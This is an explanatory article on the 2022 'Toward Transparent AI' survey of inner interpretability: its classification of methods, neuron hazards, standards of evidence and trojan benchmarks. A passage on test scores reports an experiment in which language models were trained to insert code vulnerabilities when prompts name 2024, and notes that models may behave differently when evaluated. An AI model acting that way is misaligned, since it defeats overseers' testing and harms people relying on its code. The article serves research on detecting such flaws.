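# "Toward Transparent AI": the 2022 survey of inner interpretability and its critique of the field

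## The survey and what it means by inner interpretability

*Toward Transparent AI* (2023), by Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, surveys research on explaining what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples. Its makers decide how it learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following, and nobody can read those rules in the finished program the way they can read ordinary code. Interpretability research tries to recover the rules in a form people can understand.

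The authors posted the paper in July 2022, and it appeared at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. Casper and Hadfield-Menell work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ho was at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, supported Räuker. The authors wrote for AI researchers in general, with safety as the main concern. They wanted to provide a resource on existing work, so they classified more than 300 papers. They also proposed directions for new work in fifteen discussion points, which they called somewhat "hot takes". One of these is the criticism that the field gives engineers few useful tools.

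The authors did not follow a fixed search procedure. When a reader asked how they had got through so many papers, they credited their classification, some messy shared documents, and Connected Papers, a website that maps related work. The 300 papers therefore reflect a well-read group's view of the field, and so do the authors' generalisations about what most researchers do.

### A network small enough to read

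Take a spam filter that one can work through by hand. For each email it receives two numbers: how many exclamation marks the text has and how many links. Two neurons, A and B, each compute a weighted sum of these numbers. A multiplies the exclamation marks by 1 and the links by 0. B multiplies the exclamation marks by 0 and the links by 1. These multipliers are weights, and the number a neuron arrives at is its activation. For an email with four exclamation marks and three links, A's activation is 4 and B's is 3. A and B together form a layer, and the pair (4, 3) is that layer's latent representation of the email. A last neuron then adds 1 times A to 0 times B and gets 4. Since 4 is above the filter's threshold of 3, the email goes to the spam folder. (Neurons in real networks usually also bend the sum, for instance by replacing negative results with zero. Without that step, any number of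 layers could do no more than a single weighted sum.)

During training, an algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on many correctly labeled emails and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. The developers then measure the network's performance on a test set of emails they kept out of training. A large language model works on the same principle, with billions of weights.

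### Why a good test score is not enough

Suppose that every spam email in the developers' collection had many exclamation marks and many links. The filter then gets a perfect test score, even though links don't affect its output. But a spam email with five links and no exclamation marks gets through, because A is 0 and so the output is 0. Someone who looks at the weights can see both the flaw and how to fix it. Raising the last neuron's weight on B from 0 to 1 would give the same email a score of 5.

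Developers of a real network don't know in advance which flaws to look for. Räuker and colleagues give the example of offensive language. No dataset contains every kind of offensive sentence, and nobody can write a rule that separates the offensive from the harmless, but people mostly recognise offence when they see it. Developers therefore need methods that show people unforeseen failures, and Räuker and colleagues think interpretability could offer this open-ended search while test scores cannot. Inner methods can still miss such failures, because many of them work out what a neuron does by running a set of examples through the network. Räuker and colleagues concede that these methods reveal nothing about behaviour outside those examples.

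The case against relying on test scores has grown stronger since. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much longer survey, adds that a model may recognise when it is being evaluated and behave differently. It describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt placed them in 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it placed them in 2024. Testing with prompts set in 2023 would have revealed nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations could detect whether the trigger was active. Given one case with the trigger and one without, they ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time. Looking inside the models succeeded here, but the task was easy because the researchers had planted the flaw and knew what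 to look for, and because they only had to detect it, not remove it.

The authors see other uses for interpretability besides finding flaws. When someone can show both a failure and its cause, other developers know what to watch for and have a chance of fixing the bug, as with the weight on B. After a deployed system has done harm, explaining why it acted as it did helps settle who is responsible. The authors also want to better understand how networks work, but they are wary because the same insights can make AI systems more capable. They argue that interpretability research should aim at safety first.

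"Microscope AI" means studying a network that is very good at some task in order to learn about the task. Barez and colleagues give chess and Go as examples. A network may have found solutions that its developers never anticipated, and players could learn from them if someone could extract them.

### What counts as inner

Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms a human can understand. They use "inner" to narrow this broad definition to methods that explain internal parts of a network, rather than its inputs, its outputs or the network as a whole. These parts are weights, neurons, subnetworks (sets of connected neurons and weights) and latent representations.

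The survey excludes input attribution, a large family of methods that score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Applied to the spam filter, attribution would show that exclamation marks matter and links do not. This is correct and useful to a developer, but it would not reveal that neuron B already counts the links and that the last neuron discards the count. The survey also excludes black-box techniques, which use only inputs and outputs, and adversarial techniques, which search for inputs that make a network fail.

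The authors restrict the survey to inner methods because these are popular and have some uses that other methods lack: reverse engineering the solution a network has found, guiding changes to it by hand, and understanding its mechanisms. They say they do not consider inner methods more valuable than the rest. They also discuss some methods outside this category. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs designed to fool it, has its own subsection because it tends to produce representations that are easier to interpret. The authors also see particular promise in synthesising adversarial inputs to discover unforeseen failures.

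Methods also differ in whether they apply during or after training. An intrinsic method changes training so that the resulting network is easier to interpret. For instance, the spam filter's developers could have penalised any neuron that used more than one input. A post hoc method interprets a trained network as it is, like the weight inspection above.

### Inner and mechanistic interpretability

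Many readers will know this kind of research as mechanistic interpretability. The survey uses that term more narrowly, for attempts to understand a network's computations at the level of an algorithm, for example by translating the network into pseudocode. The authors list this among the directions for future work, as an ambitious goal that could prove very valuable. The successes they could cite involved small models, simple tasks and painstaking work by experts.

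Other people use the term differently. Chris Olah coined it to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. It first appeared publicly in 2020, in a series of articles on "circuits", subnetworks that researchers treat as performing one task. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace this history and distinguish four current meanings. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research has to establish cause and effect among a network's internal representations. In the broad technical sense, it includes any study of those internals. "Mechanistic" can also refer to the work of a particular community, many of whose members came from outside the field because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI, or to interpretability research of any kind, now that the label attracts students and money.

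The broad technical sense of "mechanistic" is close to what Räuker and colleagues call "inner", while the narrow sense covers less. For example, a researcher could train a small classifier to predict the number of links in an email from the activations of A and B. This technique, called probing, would succeed because B holds that number. It is inner interpretability, but it is not mechanistic in the narrow sense, since the researcher has not shown that the filter uses the number. The filter does not use it, so an ablation, which here means switching B off to see what changes, would leave every decision the same. Barez and colleagues adopt the narrow sense in their survey. They require a study to engage with a model's internals and make causal claims, and they count probing as mechanistic once researchers intervene on what the probe has found.

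This background also explains why the survey's authors, when they announced it, pointed out that only one of its 21 subsections on methods is about circuits. They thought the AI safety community had given circuits disproportionate attention, partly because of the influence of the articles that Olah and others published in the online journal *Distill*. The count is weak evidence for this, because it depends on how the authors divided their subsections and doesn't measure how much each approach has achieved. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer better support for the complaint. They report that researchers who had studied the insides of language models since about 2016 watched newcomers reinvent their methods, and that popular guides for beginners often started their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

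The term "inner interpretability" has caught on only a little. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) and *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) both use it as the name of a field and cite the survey for it, but the papers have two authors in common.

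### A hard case: models that explain themselves

Self-explaining models produce explanations of their own reasoning that a human can easily understand, ideally with an estimate of confidence. Räuker and colleagues introduce them by noting that we could study a person's brain to learn what they are thinking, but that asking usually works better. The survey classifies these models under latent representations, even though their explanations are outputs and "inner" was supposed to exclude methods that deal with outputs.

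The label fits some of these systems well. One kind of image classifier compares each picture with a set of learned prototypes and classifies it by its resemblance to them. Its explanation, "this input resembles these examples", describes the comparison that produced the answer. A chatbot asked to justify an answer, by contrast, generates the justification as it generates any other text, and nothing in its construction ties that text to the computation behind the answer. The survey puts both in the same subsection, though the authors remark that it is very unclear how accurately such prompted explanations describe what a language model does.

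"Toward Transparent AI" judges self-explanations by three criteria from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. An explanation should be explicit, meaning direct and understandable; faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the decision; and stable, meaning that similar examples get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried to build these properties into models by starting with linear classifiers and generalising them in stages to more complex models, with extra terms in training to enforce faithfulness and stability. A chatbot's justification is usually explicit, but whether it counts as "inner" depends on whether it is faithful, which we cannot determine from its wording.

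Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether training can supply the missing connection. They studied features of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, which are directions in its internal representations that respond to a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. They fine-tuned several models to describe a given feature, using descriptions from existing interpretability tools as the reference. On features not used in training, a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74, and Qwen3-8B, from another model family, scored 70. Reusing the description of the most similar training feature scored 59, and Llama-3.1-8B without the fine-tuning scored 40.

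A model can learn to describe its own features slightly better than a stronger outsider can, but it is less clear that self-knowledge is the reason. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77, as good as the model itself. The 70B model scored only 64 before the researchers gave a head start to the component that translates the smaller model's activations into the 70B model's format, which suggests that a shared format accounts for much of the advantage. The reference descriptions are also a weak point because they came from other interpretability tools, whose mistakes the training can pass on.

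A model's self-report can be accurate even if the model has observed nothing about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers picked random preferences, expressed as weights on five attributes, and fine-tuned two models on 5,000 choices that followed from such preferences. The training data never stated the preferences. When asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with their actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was near zero for models without the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned ones were not guessing from common sense. But fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the preferences, which the models then recalled without monitoring any decision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore reserves the word "introspection" for reports that match the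 model's behaviour and also share a cause with it, and looks for that cause by intervening on the model's internals.

On this evidence, a model's self-explanation is best treated as a claim about its internals that other inner methods have to check. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models have real but highly limited introspective abilities, and suggests that building "lie detectors" for such claims could become interpretability's main job. Barez and colleagues likewise rate self-reports as fairly weak evidence, and hold that a self-report alone cannot establish that a model lacks a hidden objective. One check they recommend is ablation. If a model names a feature as the reason for its answer, switching that feature off should change the answer.

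## How the survey classifies methods: weights, neurons, subnetworks and representations

Räuker and colleagues sort inner interpretability methods by the part of the network they explain and by whether researchers apply them during training (intrinsic) or afterwards (post hoc). They also warn of hazards in studying weights and neurons.

| Part explained | Intrinsic methods | Post hoc methods | Hazards |
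|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning | Learned masks | Frivolous weights |
| Neurons | Continual learning | Dissection, feature synthesis, ablation, gradient-based attribution | Frivolous neurons, polysemantic neurons |
| Subnetworks | Sparsity, modularity | Partitioning into modules, circuits | |
| Latent representations | Self-explaining models, adversarial training, disentanglement | Concept vectors, probing, layer comparison | |

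"Toward Transparent AI" classifies methods first by the part of the network they explain, on the view that how a tool operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer with a goal than when someone applies it. As a result, related methods end up in different rows. Continual learning appears twice, and most methods for subnetworks reuse methods for weights or neurons.

### Weights

A learned mask shows which weights a network needs for a chosen task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze the weights of a trained network and gave each one a switch that started with a 90% chance of being on. They trained only the switches on the chosen task, with a penalty that pushed each switch off unless the task needed its weight. The weights whose switches are still on at the end form the subnetwork for that task.

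In one experiment, the network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. With a mask that kept only the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy was 100% on that sum and 1% on the second. When the researchers inverted the mask to remove those weights, accuracy fell to 20% on the first sum but stayed at 94% on the second. The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights, so it would be a mistake to treat either set as its general way of adding.

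Researchers looked for weights that an image classifier used for only one class. When they removed the "airplane" weights, the classifier labeled many airplanes as birds or ships. Pictures of all three tend to have blue backgrounds, so the remaining weights probably respond to the background.

The intrinsic approach to weights comes from continual learning, which tries to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones. Some of its techniques let each weight change more for certain kinds of data than for others, so researchers can describe a weight by the task it specialises in. Others add new neurons for each new task. Räuker and colleagues note that researchers did not develop these techniques to interpret networks.

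### Neurons

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scores how well a neuron's activity matches a visual concept. It uses images in which people have marked where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. The "neurons" are filters that the network applies across the whole image, so each has an activation at every location. A neuron counts as active wherever its activation is among the top 0.5% of its values. The score, called intersection over union, is the area where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true.

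In an invented dataset of 40,000 pixels, a neuron is active on 200 pixels, people labeled 250 as "dog", and 150 are in both groups. Together the groups cover 200 + 250 − 150 = 300 pixels, so the intersection over union is 150/300 = 0.5.

Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. In the example, an overlap of 18 pixels would be enough. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks rank against each other. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't make any particular neuron's label more trustworthy. They also asked people to judge the labels of neurons that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71%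 of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

Another of their experiments tested whether single neurons are worth studying. They rotated a layer's representation so that each new "neuron" was a random mixture of the 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network that reverses it in the next step gives exactly the same answers. But after the rotation, the layer detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. Individual neurons therefore line up with human concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do, at least in this network.

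Dissection can only find concepts that someone has labeled, a limit that feature synthesis avoids. Researchers start with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise a neuron's activation. If the result is full of fur and snouts, the neuron may respond to dogs. Researchers dispute whether such images help people more than real examples do.

Dissection and feature synthesis describe what activates a neuron but not what the network does with that activity. This is the other objection in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Ablation can help. If the network relies on a neuron to recognise dogs, switching that neuron off should make the network worse at recognising them. Gradient-based attribution estimates such effects from how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in the neuron, so the estimate can be wrong for larger changes.

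### Duplicate neurons and the three hazards

Suppose the dog neuron has an exact duplicate, and the next layer needs only one of them. The network classifies 90% of pictures correctly with either or both, and 60% with neither. A researcher who ablates neurons one at a time will see no change in accuracy and conclude that neither neuron matters.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) deals with such interactions by borrowing a rule from game theory for dividing a team's reward. A neuron's Shapley value is the rise in accuracy when it is added to the network, averaged over all possible orders of adding the neurons. Whichever duplicate is added first raises accuracy by 30 points, from 60% to 90%, and the other then raises it by nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of (30 + 0)/2 = 15 points.

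For neuron *i* in a network of *n* neurons, the formula is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of other neurons. V(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in S work, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. The number of sets doubles with every added neuron, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values from a sample of orderings of the neurons. They studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference to its accuracy.

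Shapley values identify neurons that single ablations miss, but they don't predict the effect of removing one neuron. If two neurons are duplicates and removing both lowers the score by 30 points, each has a Shapley value of 15 points, even though removing either one alone changes nothing.

The duplicates illustrate the hazard of **frivolous neurons**. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes prunable neurons, whose removal changes the output little, from redundant neurons, whose activity is a weighted sum of the activity of other neurons in the layer. Each duplicate is redundant and prunable on its own, but the two cannot be pruned together.

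A redundant neuron can also seem essential. Suppose the spam filter from the previous section had two copies of neuron A, which counts exclamation marks, and the last neuron multiplied them by 101 and −100. An email with four exclamation marks would still score 404 − 400 = 4. Ablating the second copy would raise the score to 404, so that copy would seem essential, although a single neuron with a weight of 1 could replace the pair. Casper and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that redundancy and prunability can occur separately. In their experiments, redundant neurons and prunable neurons both became more common as networks got wider.

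**Frivolous weights** pose the same problem. The weights leading into one of the two dog neurons may look like a careful description of a dog, but deleting them leaves accuracy at 90%. Real networks have many such weights. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) showed that pruning can uncover much smaller subnetworks that train to an accuracy comparable to the original's. The problem persists in language models. A 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, splits a one-layer model's prediction of the word "acetylcholine" into separate contributions. Even in a model this simple, it was unclear which weights are useful and which only add noise that the model tolerates.

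**Polysemantic neurons** respond to several unrelated features. In the dissection example, the neuron was active on 50 pixels outside the dogs. Suppose all 50 show car wheels, and people labeled 100 pixels as "wheel". The score for wheels is then 50/(200 + 100 − 50) = 0.2, five times the threshold. But Bau and colleagues keep only the best-scoring label for each neuron, so this one is recorded as a dog detector. An attacker who knows that it also responds to wheels could paste a wheel into a picture to push the network towards "dog". Räuker and colleagues report that researchers have exploited polysemantic neurons in such attacks. The survey left open why these neurons form, though one hypothesis was that they let a network store information more efficiently.

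### Subnetworks

Sparsity and modularity make a network's connections easier to follow. Sparse training or pruning removes most of the weights, in some cases almost 99% with little loss of accuracy. A modular network has parts that researchers can study separately, either because its designers built separate branches or because the parts must compete for access to information. Researchers have also tried to divide ordinary trained networks into modules by grouping neurons that are strongly connected to each other or have similar activity. Räuker and colleagues judge that these attempts have had very limited success.

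Circuit analysis examines one subnetwork at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a task, treat the network as a graph of connected components, and find the components that matter by swapping activations between inputs. For instance, they run a language model on "the capital of France is", but replace one component's activation with its value for "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about the country. The swap may not reveal why the answer is a city, since both prompts ask for one. The researchers then guess what each component does and test the guess.

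### Latent representations

Disentanglement involves training a network so that each neuron matches one concept, to prevent polysemantic neurons. Developers can specify the concepts and force the network to pass its information through a layer that represents them, but other information often leaks through too. They can also leave the concepts unspecified, but Räuker and colleagues cite a proof that this cannot work without assumptions about both the models and the data.

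Concept vector methods leave the trained network unchanged and link a concept to a direction in a layer's activations instead of a single neuron. To find a direction for "striped", researchers collect the layer's activations for striped and plain pictures and find the direction that best separates them. This is more general than studying single neurons, because a neuron is just one possible direction. But one direction can still represent unrelated concepts at different strengths.

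A probe can succeed even when the network ignores the property the probe predicts, as the spam filter's unused count of links showed. This is because a probe is trained only on a layer's activations and the labels, without the later layers that determine whether the information affects the answer. Sharkey and colleagues add that a probe has many chances to pick up accidental correlations in layers with many neurons. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since it may have been too simple to extract information that is there. Probes are therefore good for suggesting where to intervene.

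Researchers also compare layers to learn whether two networks represent the same things. A good measure of similarity should ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, such as the rotation in Bau and colleagues' experiment, and detect those that do. Räuker and colleagues report that two of the most common measures each fail one of these requirements.

The survey treats tokens and attention in transformers, the architecture of today's language models, as partly intrinsic and partly post hoc. Attention weights show how strongly the model draws on each earlier word, but Räuker and colleagues warn against reading them as explanations.

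### Links with other research

Räuker and colleagues claim that interpretability and adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to fool a network, support each other. As evidence that robustness helps interpretability, they cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found in 2019 that feature synthesis and other interpretability-related properties improved in classifiers trained on adversarial inputs. This is good evidence that such training produces more recognisable features, but weaker evidence that people's explanations of those features are more often correct.

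As evidence that interpretability can in turn improve robustness, the survey cites several studies that penalised networks whose outputs responded too steeply to small changes in the input. The penalty made the networks more robust, but it also directly discourages the sensitivity that attackers exploit, so the improvement may not come from interpretability. The survey's other two links are more practical. Researchers use interpretability tools to design attacks, and they use successful attacks to learn which features a network has.

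Continual learning and modularity can both give weights and neurons recognisable jobs. Csordás and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled, and froze the weights each task used. Each task needed only a new first layer, but the network shared few weights between tasks until it ran short of free ones. One could label its weights by task, but the labels would hide that the tasks were nearly identical.

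Compressing a network should make it easier to interpret by removing unneeded parts, but the evidence is mixed. One study in the survey found that the neurons left after compression were easier to interpret. Another dissected pruned networks and found no improvement in interpretability.

### Where later methods fit

Sparse autoencoders became prominent after the survey. They address superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and having only a few active at a time. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent "dog" as (1, 0), "wheel" as (0, 1) and "grass" as (0.7, 0.7). The activation (1.4, 1.4) could then mean 2 units of grass, or 1.4 units each of dog and wheel. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of such directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them.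 Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so here it would choose grass, which would be wrong if the picture showed a dog beside a wheel.

The reconstructions also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues report that replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders had good features for refusing harmful requests when trained on chats, but not when trained on general text.

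Sparse autoencoders fit the survey's scheme well as a post hoc method for latent representations. They are meant to disentangle these representations without retraining the network, and they find concept vectors without a predefined list of concepts. Their practical usefulness is disputed.

Graphs of interacting features, which usually rely on transcoders, are harder to classify. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, whereas a transcoder approximates how one of the network's processing steps transforms them (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders whose features can contribute to all later layers, and substituted them for the corresponding parts of a language model. For a given prompt, they drew arrows between features, each with a strength equal to the first feature's activation times the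 weight connecting it to the second.

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right position, and from there to "DAG". It doesn't show why the model attended to those words, because the researchers held its attention patterns fixed. For an 18-layer model, the substitute model predicted the same next word piece as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easy ones. To study a single prompt, they add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly. The two models can still produce the same output through different mechanisms, so the researchers also changed features in the original model. The effects generally agreed with the graph, with some exceptions.

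The arrows form a circuit, which belongs under subnetworks, but they connect directions in latent representations, which the survey treats as a separate category. The circuit also describes a substitute network, and the survey has no obvious category for explanations of a model that stands in for the one being studied. The approach has spread anyway. In August 2025, Neuronpedia published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the approach to a model that handles images as well as text.

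Weight decomposition splits up the network's own weights instead of using a substitute. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and related methods, the pieces must add up to the original weights, and each input should need only a few pieces. The spam filter's first layer would split into one piece that counts exclamation marks and another that counts links. The last neuron doesn't use the link count, so no email needs the second piece, which exposes the filter's flaw.

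Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a language model with 67 million weights. For each input, they searched for the most damaging way to switch off the supposedly unnecessary pieces, and trained the decomposition to withstand it. This guards against pieces that cancel each other out, so that removing both is harmless but removing one is not. They found interpretable computations spread over several attention heads, the units that move information between words. They also changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing its weights by hand. In a forum post about the paper, they call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, but 67 million weights is tiny by current standards.

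This post hoc method for weights also fits more than one of the survey's classes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that one mechanism may span several layers, which makes it a subnetwork. A single weight can also be divided among many mechanisms, so, unlike with a mask, one can't list the weights that belong to each.

The survey's classes start from parts that a network's designers chose. Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper, argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. They propose three steps: decomposing the network into the right parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. Sparse autoencoders and weight decomposition belong to the first step, and feature synthesis to the second. Probing falls under a separate, "concept-based" approach, which starts with a human concept and looks for the part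 that represents it. Some methods are hard to place in this scheme too. Dissection starts with a neuron but can only choose its description from a list of human concepts, and ablation can either suggest a description or test one.

An engineer can find the options for working with a particular neuron more quickly in the survey. The later scheme makes it easier to see how far an explanation has progressed, because an untested description stops at the second step.

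## When an explanation of a network counts as tested

Räuker and colleagues hold that interpretability methods produce hypotheses about a network, which researchers too often present as conclusions. A synthesised image that excites a neuron suggests a role for it, but the neuron may not play that role, or may play others too. Plausible explanations are often wrong. Many have failed simple sanity checks, and researchers have easily found counterexamples to others. An explanation therefore deserves trust only as far as its predictions have been tested and found correct, and only for the kind of data used in those tests.

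The survey cites good examples of explanations that failed. Its claim that the mistake is "pervasive" rests on three earlier critiques, and it presents none of them as a count. Casper later examined the four papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, that had "interpretability" in the title, and judged that none tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. The sample is very small, and Casper both set the standard and applied it, but selecting papers by title prevented him from picking the worst examples.

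### Grades of evidence

The weakest evidence in the survey's ranking is that an explanation looks right, as when someone views a synthesised image and says that a neuron detects snakes. A simple prediction that comes true is better evidence, for instance that the neuron activates more reliably for pictures with snakes than for pictures without. The best evidence is that the explanation helps someone do something useful with the network, such as fooling it, editing it to change its behaviour predictably, or reverse-engineering its solution.

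Suppose the neuron fires on 95% of pictures with snakes and 10% of other pictures. The simple prediction then holds by a wide margin. In a test on 500 pictures with snakes and 500 without, the neuron would fire 475 + 50 = 525 times, and about 90% of those firings would be on snakes. But suppose that after deployment only 1 picture in 100 shows a snake. Among 10,000 pictures, the neuron would fire on 95 of the 100 with snakes and 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 9% of its 1,085 firings would be on snakes. The neuron may really respond to coiled shapes, including ropes and garden hoses. An engineer who used it as a snake alarm would get about ten false alarms for every snake it detected, a problem that testing the simple prediction did not reveal.

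Casper makes the same three-way division in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of forum posts from 2023, but is harsher about the middle grade. A test can be quantitative and still measure the wrong thing, as when researchers grade a tool by the quantity they trained it to optimise. And if researchers invent a new test for every paper, they can choose one that makes their method look good. Casper also expands on what counts as useful, listing three options in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*: predicting how a network will handle interesting new inputs, controlling it by changing its parameters, and replacing it with a simpler program.

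Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, grade evidence by the causal claim it supports. For example, if a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a harmful request, this shows only that the activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that they influence refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't yet show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt need even stronger evidence.

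The survey's middle grade doesn't separate correlations from interventions in this way. Its top grade is also incomplete, because an explanation can be useful on one set of data and fail on another. Joshi and colleagues report that interventions that look effective on benchmarks frequently stop working when the data change.

### Cherry-picking and the pictures of neurons

Many papers present a few striking successes, often on toy models. Räuker and colleagues accept that such examples can illustrate a method, but object to using them to judge it. Readers who see only the successes may overestimate a method that works well on only a fraction of cases. The field may also drift towards methods that can explain only simple mechanisms. The survey recommends testing methods on cases chosen at random or by an adversary. For example, researchers who study circuits should also try to explain randomly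 chosen neurons inside a circuit, or look for the circuits behind randomly chosen subtasks. They should also report when a method succeeds only sometimes.

Feature visualisation, a form of feature synthesis, became the main case in this dispute. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, contains many vivid examples, but Casper complained that typical images are much harder to read than the ones on its cover. He also pointed out that the article checks its interpretation of one neuron against real pictures that excite it, and asked why one shouldn't just use the real pictures. A reader replied that the article had answered this. Two neurons can fire on similar pictures but respond to different aspects of them, and synthesis can show which aspect each one responds to. Casper agreed that synthesised images are a useful supplement, but still thought testing them on a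 task would have made a much stronger case.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) had already run a test of this kind in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people example images that strongly or weakly activate one unit of an image classifier, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthesised images and 92% when they were real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident when the examples were photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

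Participants clearly did better with real photographs, but the task favored photographs. The ones they studied and the ones they judged came from the same collection, and Borowski and colleagues used only extreme activations to give participants the best chance. A participant could succeed by noticing that the unit responds to pictures of dogs, without knowing whether it responds to the fur or the snout. Testing the advantage that Casper's reader had in mind would require photographs that show only the fur or only the snout.

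The study also measured the effect of cherry-picking, which is rarely done. Participants did slightly better on units hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, this part of the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it gives no sign that the visualisations worked only for the hand-picked units.

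### Planting flaws in order to find them

It is hard to tell whether an explanation of a trained network is right, because there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. Räuker and colleagues favour a solution that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had suggested, in which researchers plant a flaw in a network and judge tools by how well they help people find it.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, built such a test from trojans, planted flaws that make a network misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input. They took an image classifier and trained it further on data that included a few pictures with a trigger and a false label. They planted twelve trojans, four of each type:

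- **Patch:** a small image pasted onto the picture. For example, a smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- **Style:** a texture applied to the whole picture. A ladle in the style of wood grain becomes a "capuchin".
- **Natural feature:** an object that is really in the picture. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

The network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary test score would hardly have revealed the trojans.

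The researchers first tested 16 input attribution methods by comparing each one's map of important areas, pixel by pixel, with the patch's true position. Most methods almost always scored worse than a blank map. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, often scored better. This scoring is strict because a map can draw a person's attention to the patch without tracing its outline. But a blank map is easy to beat, since a map that marked only one correct pixel would score higher. Attribution also requires pictures that contain the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have.

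The other test covered nine methods that can work without such pictures, either by synthesising features that push the network towards a given class or by searching for natural ones. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method reached 50%, and the score later competitors had to beat was 49%. Using all nine methods together worked best overall, since they failed on different trojans. No method was generally successful on the style trojans.

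People learned less from visualisations of ten inner neurons that strongly promoted the target class than from visualisations of the output neuron for that class. Feature visualisation of the output neuron was one of the better methods or one of the worst, depending on how the image was constructed.

Several of the strongest individual methods came from Casper's own earlier work, which is a reason to want tests by other groups. Casper and colleagues warn that the results may depend on details of the survey, and that a low score is not strong evidence against a tool, since the tool may be useful for something else.

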